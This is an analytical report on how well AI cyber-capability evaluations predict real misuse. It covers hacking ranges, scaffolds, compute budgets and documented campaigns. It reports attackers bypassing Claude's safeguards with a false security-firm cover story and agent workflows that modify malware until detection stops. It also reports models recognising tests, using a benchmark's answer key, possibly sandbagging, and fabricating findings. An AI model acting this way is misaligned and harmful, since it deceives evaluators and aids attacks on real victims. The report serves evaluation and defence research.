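The successful attacks involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and its Elite level had seven challenges. But GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, which AISI also calls hardened, in every completed run. These results can both be right, because a carefully configured company network and a product at Irregular's highest level are different obstacles. A claim that a model can or can't defeat "hardened" targets is therefore of little use without a description of the targets.

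GPT-6 Astra also did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly with each level until it fell to zero. The number of challenges was modest, so this could be chance. It could also mean that different things are difficult for human experts and AI models, in which case it would be risky to use a model's score at one level to predict its score at the next.

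Defenders have started running such tests on their own systems. AISI ran several leading models against its staging environment, a private copy of its systems with exactly the same detection tools as the live version, and every model found something worth fixing. UK officials wanted to try models on publicly available government code because evaluations in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in the real world, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a joint text by the UK's science ministry and its cyber security centre. Testers can't run a model against companies that haven't agreed to it, which limits how realistic these tests can be. Some evaluation runs have nevertheless reached outsiders by accident, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* recounts.

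Standard tests can also hide differences between models. Suppose two models score equally on a hacking benchmark of short, tidy exercises, but only one copes well when a real network behaves unexpectedly. That model would be more dangerous, but the benchmark wouldn't show the difference.

### From capability to risk

A perfectly realistic test would still measure only what a model can do. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object that many researchers treat success on hacking challenges as direct evidence of risk. Assessing a risk normally means identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps a little in estimating its frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works.

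Whether attackers adopt a model also depends on things the benchmark doesn't measure. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of the network equipment company Cisco, ask whether the model cuts attackers' costs, works for people with little expertise, and helps attackers reach many more victims and avoid detection. The damage then depends on who the attackers are, whether the model makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many more people can attempt an attack.

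Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main historical example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to obtain passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what held phishers back, though they accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. Fluent prose may even have been the wrong thing to test, because one theory holds that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

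They also built their own test around a kind of misuse that developers had already documented. Its 100 prompts resemble questions an attacker might ask a chatbot in the middle of a job, such as a request for help with a faulty script, and don't mention the criminal purpose. The three models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, complied with 90 to 99 per cent of the prompts and answered 33 to 55 per cent correctly.

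Phrasing seems to have made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 93 per cent of these prompts but only 8 per cent of the blunt requests in an existing benchmark, such as one for instructions on hacking into people's accounts. The two sets also differ in content, so phrasing can't explain the whole gap. But a developer who tested only the blunt requests would have greatly overestimated how well refusals protect against a discreet attacker. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk from this kind of help as moderate, because it speeds up familiar techniques but doesn't let complete novices carry out attacks or experts reach many more victims.

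To fix this, they want researchers to work with the security teams who see real attacks and to build tests around documented attacker behaviour. They also want evaluators to compare a model with the tools attackers already have, and to report how much an attack costs and how much skill it takes. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for evaluating cyberattack capabilities follows part of this advice by using recorded attempts to misuse AI in real attacks to choose what to test. This keeps the tests close to what attackers want, but it also ties them to what attackers tried with earlier models. The tests may therefore miss a kind of attack that nobody attempted because no model could help with it.

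Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework has held up better than their conclusion. When they wrote, running an AI hacking agent often required custom software and "immense skill", which they took as a reason to expect slow adoption. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only an objective and, typically, $168 of computing to take over Zero Energy. The framework's questions about cost and ease of use now have very different answers, at least for anyone who can get round the safeguards.

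They also consider the objection that broad testing serves as an early warning, because nobody can predict which abilities attackers will adopt. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. That is reasonable advice for people building defences, but the objection is stronger when the aim is to judge what AI can do. For example, steady phishing figures in 2023 were not evidence that models couldn't write phishing emails.

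### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes users' conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI uses the proportion of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and can then check the forecast against real traffic.

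The researchers tested this simulation on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that have caused trouble before, was correct for 7 of the 13. But in forecasting GPT-5.4's rates across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was on how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2.

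Models that use tools are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had the original code, records of earlier responses and other aids, a judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without the aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent. Socket reports that in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

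The method is much less useful for rare, deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. The chance is about 10 per cent. Even if a million conversations contained no cases, the true rate could be as high as three per million, at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean 3,000 cases in a billion conversations.

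A larger sample would capture more rare behavior, but it still might not include the people who intend harm. The ChatGPT experiments left out temporary chats, business accounts, API use and everyone who hadn't let OpenAI use their data. People planning a crime may well be over-represented among those excluded users. The method also replays only a single reply, so it misses attackers who reword a request until the model complies. And the conversations come from people who were using an older model. Criminals who had no use for a model that couldn't break into computer systems might start using a successor that can. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, but they acknowledge that this wouldn't be enough if a model's new abilities create dangers that old conversations don't bring out.

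### When the model recognises the test

An advantage of replayed conversations is that a model can rarely tell them from real ones. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a particular name were often enough for it to identify a test.

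There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made it act covertly more often. Encouraging it to think about being under evaluation made it do so less often.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as P_T − P_D, where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in a recognisable test and P_D is how often it occurs in conditions like ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs and passes because its developer accepts up to 10 per cent. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes 25 per cent of the time in use, which is well over that limit.

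Running more of the same tests can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests and in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One always shows a given behaviour in tests and never in use, while the other shows it half the time in both. Each scores 50 per cent when averaged over an equal mixture of the two settings. An evaluator has to compare the settings directly, but some tasks, such as contest puzzles, may have no version that looks like ordinary use.

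Vishwarupe and colleagues consider it safe to claim that a model can do something under the observed conditions, however much its behavior differs between testing and deployment. GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of Zero Energy 12 times, whether or not it suspected that the company was fictional. A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

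A model can also score higher because it recognizes that it is being tested. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. This took considerable skill, but not quite the skill the test was meant to measure. A model that believes a network is simulated may attack it more readily than it would a real one.

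### Real breaches as tests

A real break-in avoids most of these difficulties because the network and its defenders are real, but nobody controls how hard it is, which makes it a weaker test. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed at Zero Energy and the two Astra models never did. All three attacked the same version, so the contrast probably reflects a difference between the models. After a real attack, the victim repairs the vulnerability, so nobody can send a second model against the same network in the same condition.

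Attackers also prefer weak targets. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 companies have ignored a well-known security update for two years. A criminal who has an AI look for the missing update and use a published method might break into all 50. This would sound far worse than 12 successes against one simulated company, but it would demonstrate much less skill. Similarly, the hacktivist in Anthropic's records got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, but without knowing how well the 42 organisations defended themselves, nobody can say whether that campaign took more skill than solving The Last Ones.

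A breach can also demonstrate abilities that ranges don't test. An intruder who stays inside a monitored network for three weeks, works out which files are valuable and removes them unnoticed has done several things that Zero Energy did not require, even if getting in was easy. To compare the two, investigators would need to describe the victim's defences as carefully as AISI describes its ranges, including which updates were missing, whether anybody was monitoring the network and whether the attacker already had a password.

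A harder test isn't always more realistic. A small business with out-of-date servers and no security staff has more in common with The Last Ones than with Zero Energy, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure against Zero Energy is no reason to think such a business would be safe from the model.

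## Elicitation effort and the skill of the operator

If many misusers are unskilled, their attacks should fall short of what skilled operators could do with the same models. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the operator's lack of skill limited the attack and that testers would get more out of the model. Both assumptions hold in some recorded cases but not others.

### An unskilled attacker and 600 firewalls

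In a campaign that fits this argument, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that guard the edge of an organisation's network, in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, describes the attacker as an individual or small group with low to medium technical skill, probably motivated by money. The attacker searched the internet for firewalls with exposed control pages and weak passwords, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

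The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help write software, plan the attacks and decide what to do inside victims' networks. Amazon's investigators say that so much custom software would normally point to a well-resourced development team. The attacker copied the complete database of login credentials at several organisations.

The attacker mostly failed when trying anything beyond the simplest methods. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but when a network differed from the plan, the attacker couldn't adapt them or work out why an attack had failed. When defences were better, the attacker moved on to easier victims. AWS could see these failures only because the attacker, unlike more careful ones, had left unencrypted working notes on a server that anyone could access.

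A better operator would probably have got further with the same AI services. A good scaffold automatically gives the model its error messages and asks for another approach. But some of the failures had little to do with skill, because even an expert can't use a flaw that the victim has already repaired, and there may be no other way in. Amazon doesn't say how many failures were of this kind. The campaign therefore shows what a low-skilled person could do to poorly protected networks with the AI of early 2026, but it is weak evidence of how much more the models could have done.

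### What each side has to work with

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would specify these before a test, because they often don't make clear which attacker they are imitating. The table similarly compares AISI's hacking tests with two real attackers. The second is the Russian espionage group that Anthropic found among its users.

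| | AISI's hacking tests | Firewall attacker | Russian espionage group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The newest, with safeguards off in some tests | At least two commercial AI services | Claude models below the most powerful class |
| Operator's skill | Specialist | Low to medium | High |
| Scaffolding | Often simple and standard, so that scores are comparable | Mostly scripts written by AI | Custom workflows that ran much of the operation |
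| Effort | A fixed budget, often with five attempts per task | Over five weeks of activity | No known limit |
| Targets | Set tasks and simulated networks | Hundreds of poorly protected devices | More than 20 chosen organisations |
| Feedback | Confirmation that a task is solved | Whether a login or attack worked | Whether security products detected its malware |

Testers' main advantages are early access to the strongest models and the option of removing safeguards. There are many attackers, and they have time and can copy each other's methods. In November 2025 Anthropic described the scaffolding used in a suspected state-sponsored campaign. Anyone can now download much of the same scaffolding in public attack frameworks such as PentAGI. Some attackers don't pay for their computing. In one case, criminals stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

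### How much a scaffold can add

In Project Naptime, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran a test that Meta had published and raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5 per cent to 71 and then to 100. In Meta's version, the model read a program's source code and had to reply at once with an input that would exploit the flaw. It couldn't write out its reasoning or run anything. Glazunov and Brand gave it tools for browsing the code, running calculations and watching the program as it ran, and allowed it up to 16 steps per attempt. Software checked its answers.

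Repetition alone achieved much less than the new scaffold, which reached a perfect score with ten attempts. With Meta's setup, Glazunov and Brand measured 2 per cent on one attempt and 20 per cent over twenty. Every success was partial and earned half marks, and they expected the score to level off at around 50 per cent with further attempts.

The gain was smaller on a second class of flaw, memory corruption. The new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 32 to 55 per cent over twenty attempts, and only from 26 to 32 per cent on a single attempt. These figures come from tests in which both setups used the same crash detector and the researchers had removed an accidental shortcut from some of the test programs. Before those changes, the model scored 76 per cent with the new scaffold and twenty attempts, compared with a published score of 16 per cent.

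How much a scaffold helps also depends on the model. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21 per cent on buffer overflows over twenty attempts, compared with 19 per cent under Meta's setup. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26 per cent at first, and as much as 72 per cent after Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a flaw. An unskilled operator could easily leave out such a sentence.

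Glazunov and Brand caution that such exercises always contain a flaw, whereas much of real security research is knowing where to look. But Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that a successor system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro later found an unreported flaw in real software, the database program SQLite, early enough to be fixed before release.

In this case Meta's testers elicited the model's capabilities poorly, and outsiders did better. The outsiders were well-intentioned professionals, but a skilled attacker could have built something similar.

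### What a bigger budget buys

An operator needs expertise to build a good scaffold, but mostly money to increase the computing budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how a larger budget affects a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes 80 per cent of the time. For leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthens the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours, according to AISI, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated takeover, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

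Newer models gain more from a larger token budget. AISI estimates that the past year's progress looks about 60 per cent steeper when models are given 50 million tokens than when they are given 2.5 million. A laboratory that keeps its old token limit will therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

Attackers can afford budgets of this size. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, reports that AISI runs with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens gains about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but adds ten times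 as much cost.

An attacker can spend an entire budget on one target, but testers have to spread theirs over many tasks, models and repetitions. At $10 a run, giving ten models five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $35,500. Low skill therefore doesn't imply a small budget per target, and an amateur may be able to spend more on one target than a cautious laboratory can spend on one task.

More computing helps most when a model can tell whether it has succeeded. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, letting models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 25 percentage points when they learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. On HealthBench, a medical test, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points. In the paper's hacking tasks, models always learned when they had succeeded. Real attackers can see whether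 a password works, but nobody confirms that they have found the most valuable files.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares spending on attack and defence. Success on a set of hacking challenges rose with the budget, but in an exercise on investigating an intrusion, the extra money often went on more searches after the agent had already missed the essential clue. This is weak evidence because there was only one benchmark on each side, but it suggests that tests with small budgets may understate AI's usefulness to attackers more than its usefulness to defenders.

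### Weak testing in academic papers

Academic tests often fall well short of good elicitation. *Frontier Lag* is an audit of 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It compares the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It was growing by about 4 points a year.

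Those figures rely heavily on estimated dates, because only 18 per cent of the papers available in full gave a testing date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have inflated the overall figure, or researchers who report dates may also choose better models.

The papers also report little about elicitation. Of the full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21 per cent reported whether it was on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Small losses in performance can accumulate. If nine independent choices each preserve 95 per cent of a model's performance, together they preserve 63 per cent.

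The audit didn't rerun any of the tests, so it doesn't show how many conclusions would change with a better model or setup. It also leaves out security evaluations, so it doesn't measure how well AISI or the developers elicit dangerous abilities. But it does mean that someone misusing a current model with a reasonable scaffold may be getting more from AI than the academic literature suggests.

### Novices on biology tasks

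The best evidence on unskilled operators comes from a trial by Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and working without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and typically did one long task, either with AI or without it.

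The AI group could use several models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the comparison group had the internet but no language models. The study had eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer. Participants had an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions. They earned an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers.

According to the paper, people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was just over 17 per cent with AI and about 5 per cent without it, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold difference.

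AI helped on seven of the eight task sets. It raised the average score from 5 to 28 per cent on a virology test and from 10 to 41 per cent on questions about human pathogens. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which people without AI scored 58 per cent and people with it scored 53, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone doing this exercise had received the key scientific paper, so AI had less to add.

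Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. On the virology test, the novices scored 28 per cent and the experts 22 per cent. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had an hour and a half, so the results don't show that a novice with AI would beat an expert given the same time.

The models usually did better alone than with the novices. The main exceptions are hard to interpret. Some questions in Humanity's Last Exam were available online. On the pathogen questions, novices with AI and the average model tied at 41 per cent. The novices beat the average model on the long virology exercise, but two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and received zeros for their refusals.

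The novices struggled to judge the models' answers. About 83 per cent tried to check them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. When people with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Their results therefore understate how much correct information the models could provide, and a low-skilled misuser's results might do the same.

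Safeguards were probably less of an obstacle than lack of knowledge, but the trial's evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The paper says that 89.6 per cent of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information. In fact, language models searched participants' written comments for signs of difficulty and found none in that share of cases. A participant who met a refusal but didn't mention it would be counted as having no difficulty. The method was also evidently unreliable, because it recorded refusals by AI for 22 per cent of people in the comparison condition, who had no AI.

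The trial supports the claim about unskilled misusers when the work is done on a screen, but a separate trial in a physical laboratory found no significant benefit from AI.

### Members of the public with medical chatbots

A larger experiment on a harmless subject shows how a model's ability can be lost in use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

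The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, which was worse than the control group. The chatbots alone correctly judged what to do next 56.3 per cent of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, no better than the control group.

Bean and colleagues found that the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. A typical conversation produced about two possible conditions. Only a third of these suggestions were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking them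 out.

A criminal using AI could lose information in the same ways, by describing a network badly or ignoring the one useful suggestion. But a computer usually shows when an attack has failed, so a persistent attacker has a chance to correct the mistake. The participants got no such feedback, and a novice planning a biological experiment would get none until the laboratory work began. The medical result is therefore probably a better guide to novices in biology than to hackers. The chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) were much weaker than today's, and newer ones may ask better questions.

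Testers can't easily avoid the expense of human trials by having another model play the user. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to the real patients' results. An evaluator who used simulated novices might likewise overestimate what real novices could achieve.

### Attackers without the newest models

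Some of the gap between misuse and test results comes from differences in the models used, not in the skill of the operators. Apart from the one distillation case, none of the misuse that Anthropic reported up to August 2026 involved its Fable-class or Mythos-class models. AISI was already testing Mythos Preview in April. In those tests, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow hacking exercises, even when limited to only 2.5 million tokens.

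Restricted access is one reason for the difference. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, and even an expert can't demonstrate the abilities of a model they can't use. Anthropic also says that safeguards on the two classes greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Some misuse may also have escaped detection. Whatever the reason, the published cases provide almost no evidence about what these models could do for an attacker.

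Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag the frontier by six months to a year. AISI had previously found that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, frontier models can handle tasks roughly 2.4 times as long as attackers' models can if the attackers' models are six months behind, and about 5.9 times as long if they are a year behind. These multiples apply to test tasks and may not carry over to real attacks.

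The lag varies and could shrink suddenly. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and attackers can already run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. They could therefore do considerably more harm without becoming more skilled.

### When attackers do better than testers

Some attackers are good at elicitation and have resources that a test can't reproduce. The Russian espionage group built automated workflows in which AI agents checked whether security products had started to detect its malware. When one had, the agents modified the malware and tried again, and were designed to continue until the detection stopped. The human operators intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions. AISI's ranges don't give a model months of feedback from real security products, so real-world misuse may show more of a model's ability to evade detection than the tests do.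 However, Anthropic doesn't report how often the agents failed.

Criminals have also used AI on a scale that testers would struggle to match. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

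Attackers also benefit from being numerous. Suppose 1,000 groups independently try to get a model to do something, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a better method than the testers did. The chance that at least one succeeds is 86 per cent. If the groups copied each other, their attempts would be less independent and that chance would be lower, but a successful method would also spread quickly.

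Testers find it particularly hard to assess whether a model would help state weapons programmes. Zhang notes that in February 2026, even after extensive evaluation, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

Real-world misuse is therefore most likely to understate a model's capability when an amateur used an ordinary setup and experts have tested the same model thoroughly. When the attackers were skilled and had better feedback, more time or better scaffolding than the testers, the laboratory score may understate capability instead, and the attack may be better evidence of what the model can do with human help. Investigators cannot identify such cases just by how impressive the attack was, since, according to Anthropic, sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

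An attack may not even establish a minimum capability for any one model. The firewall attacker sometimes used a second AI service to help move through a victim's network, so those intrusions establish a minimum only for what the attacker and the two services could do together.

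## What the humans contributed

A person can do very little of the work in an AI-assisted attack and still determine whether it succeeds. Someone who spends ten minutes on an operation that takes an AI all day may have done the one thing the AI couldn't do, or may just have approved what it would have done anyway. Recorded misuse overstates what the AI could do alone only if the person's contribution was necessary, and investigators rarely publish enough detail to show whether it was.

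### Thirty targets and a few approvals

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work (hands-on steps such as exploring networks, testing weaknesses and sorting stolen data) and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort.

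Critics have disputed how well the evidence supports this account, but the percentages would be easy to misread even if they were accurate. Anthropic based them on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its fastest, Claude carried out several operations per second, so any measure of activity gives far more weight to fast, repetitive work by software than to a person typing "yes". The percentages also cover only "tactical" work, which excludes the decision about whom to attack.

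Anthropic reports how long Claude and the operator each worked in two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and developing a way to exploit it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. The operator's share of the combined time was therefore between about 1 and 14 per cent.

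The operators approved requests, but before the attacks began they had also chosen the targets and built a framework that connected Claude to security tools, most of them standard and open-source. The framework divided each attack into small tasks, assigned them to separate Claude agents and tracked progress. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security companies, which led Claude to treat the attacks as defensive tests.

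During the attacks, the operators decided whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen logins to go deeper, and what data to take and keep. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these decisions they made. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Its results included logins that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries. After the attacks, the operators seem to have handed their access to other teams.

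### Which contributions were necessary

A human contribution was necessary if the operation would have failed, or done much worse, had the AI done that part itself. As the ten-step attack showed, this can't be determined from the proportion of steps that people carried out, so each human contribution to the GTG-1002 operation has to be assessed separately.

The importance of the approvals depends on how often the operators refused. Suppose Claude proposes 30 attacks, and each has a one in five chance of being a blunder that sets off an alarm and ends the campaign. A reviewer who rejects the blunders lets about 24 attacks go ahead. Without a reviewer, an average of only four go ahead before the alarm. But if the operators approved every proposal, automatic approval would have worked equally well. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused. The operators may also have kept the decision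 for themselves out of caution, since a spy agency presumably cares which governments it breaks into, however competent its software.

Checking results was probably more important. Anthropic regards fabrication as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but some invented results are much easier to catch than others. A program can find out whether a stolen password works by trying it. Anthropic reports that in one of its 2026 cases, a Russian-speaking extortionist's workflow retested its agents' findings for working access before adding them to a report. But recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public, or that nobody in the intelligence service wants it, requires knowledge that the operators had and Claude probably didn't.

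The framework was essential to the campaign, but it isn't evidence against Claude's autonomous capability, because the operators built it beforehand. They also needed to build it only once and could then use it against all 30 targets.

In practice, the operators also needed their cover story, because Claude might have refused without it. But the story only overcame a safeguard, so it is not evidence of what the model cannot do.

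GTG-1002's operators chose the targets themselves. Whether that counts as helping the AI depends on the task. If the task is to break into a named ministry, the name is part of the instructions, but if it is to collect intelligence useful to a government, choosing the ministry is a large part of the work.

Tang and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of a small human contribution. The best autonomous agent in their university hacking contest failed five of the 17 challenges. They then asked its developers to retry those five with a person watching and occasionally stepping in. Together, the agent and the person solved two more, which raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, enough to have won the contest.

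On one of the two challenges, the person intervened three times. They stopped the agent from repeatedly trying to run a program that couldn't run in its environment, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested that it examine more of the code. The interventions were a tiny share of the work, but without them the agent had used up its budget and solved nothing. The firewall was part of the test setup, though, so needing help with the blocked file doesn't show a limit of the model. The developers also knew which challenges to concentrate on, and nobody gave the agent the same extra time alone, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again.

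### Refining a workflow

By 2026, some operators were involved even less. The Russian espionage group described earlier, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, had AI workflows that chose and registered web domains, set up hosting, sent deceptive emails and watched for recipients who fell for them. Its operators mainly refined the workflows' instructions.

That description comes from the account of the group's phishing and may not apply to everything it did. During break-ins, Claude ran commands on victims' systems and moved through their networks "under the actor's direction", which suggests closer supervision. People still set the targets and reviewed what the AI took. GTG-20006 was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and in companies that supply military drones. People chose that focus, and AI helped to compile lists of people to target.

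Refining a workflow is also easy to undervalue, because one correction improves every later run. If an operator spends an hour fixing a workflow that then runs for ten hours, the operator contributed 9 per cent of the total hours. If it runs for 1,000 hours, the operator contributed 0.1 per cent, although the correction is the same and may be just as necessary. A falling human share may therefore mean only that operators are using their workflows for longer.

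A Chinese-speaking group in the same set of cases, GTG-10007, divided the work differently. Its AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, including while the operators were away, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The operators spent most of their time developing the system, using its output and taking part in live intrusions. They may have joined the intrusions because the AI needed help there, or because a mistake on a victim's network has worse consequences than one in a laboratory, and Anthropic's account is consistent with both explanations.

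### Hiring people for the video calls

In a dating-app fraud that Anthropic calls GTG-15001, people did work that Claude couldn't do. A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to impersonate many of the people on them, while advertising the service as entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude handled about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 personas, in conversations with at least 25,000 users.

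About a quarter of the profiles users saw belonged to real people the studio had hired as gig workers. They made live video calls and followed users on social media, which made the apps look genuine. A smaller model from another company gave these workers three suggested replies to each message, and they tapped one. A third model produced images for the profiles.

Claude did most of the work, but people could have replaced it. At 30 seconds each, 2.36 million messages would take one person about 20,000 hours, or about 175 people 14 eight-hour days. Hiring them might have made the fraud unprofitable, but the work wouldn't have required any unusual skill. Claude could not have replaced the workers on live calls, however much time it had.

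Anthropic doesn't report how many calls the workers made. The studio may not have needed many, since a user who has seen one match on video has less reason to doubt the rest. The studio also instructed Claude's personas to deflect requests for calls, and its software sometimes played recorded video when no worker was free. The fraud would probably have continued without the workers, but users would have been more suspicious. Claude can't generate live video, but a system that does so convincingly could take over the calls, and the same fraud would then need fewer people.

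The table compares who supplied what in the three main cases.

| | GTG-1002: espionage, 2025 | GTG-20006: espionage, 2026 | GTG-15001: dating apps, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and targets | People | People set the priorities; AI helped compile lists | The studio; victims came to the apps themselves |
| Tools and software | People built the framework, mostly around existing tools | People designed the workflows; AI rebuilt the malware | The studio, with Claude |
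| Infrastructure | People | Largely AI workflows | The studio, partly through resellers of AI access |
| Most of the execution | Claude, 80 to 90 per cent of tactical work | AI workflows | Claude, about 2.36 million messages |
| Checking | People reviewed Claude's findings | AI tested whether security products detected the malware; people reviewed what it took | Software tracked which users had become suspicious |
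| Live contact with victims | None reported | None reported | Hired workers |
| Use of the results | Other teams appear to have taken over the access | The group used stolen data to choose further targets | The studio collected users' payments |

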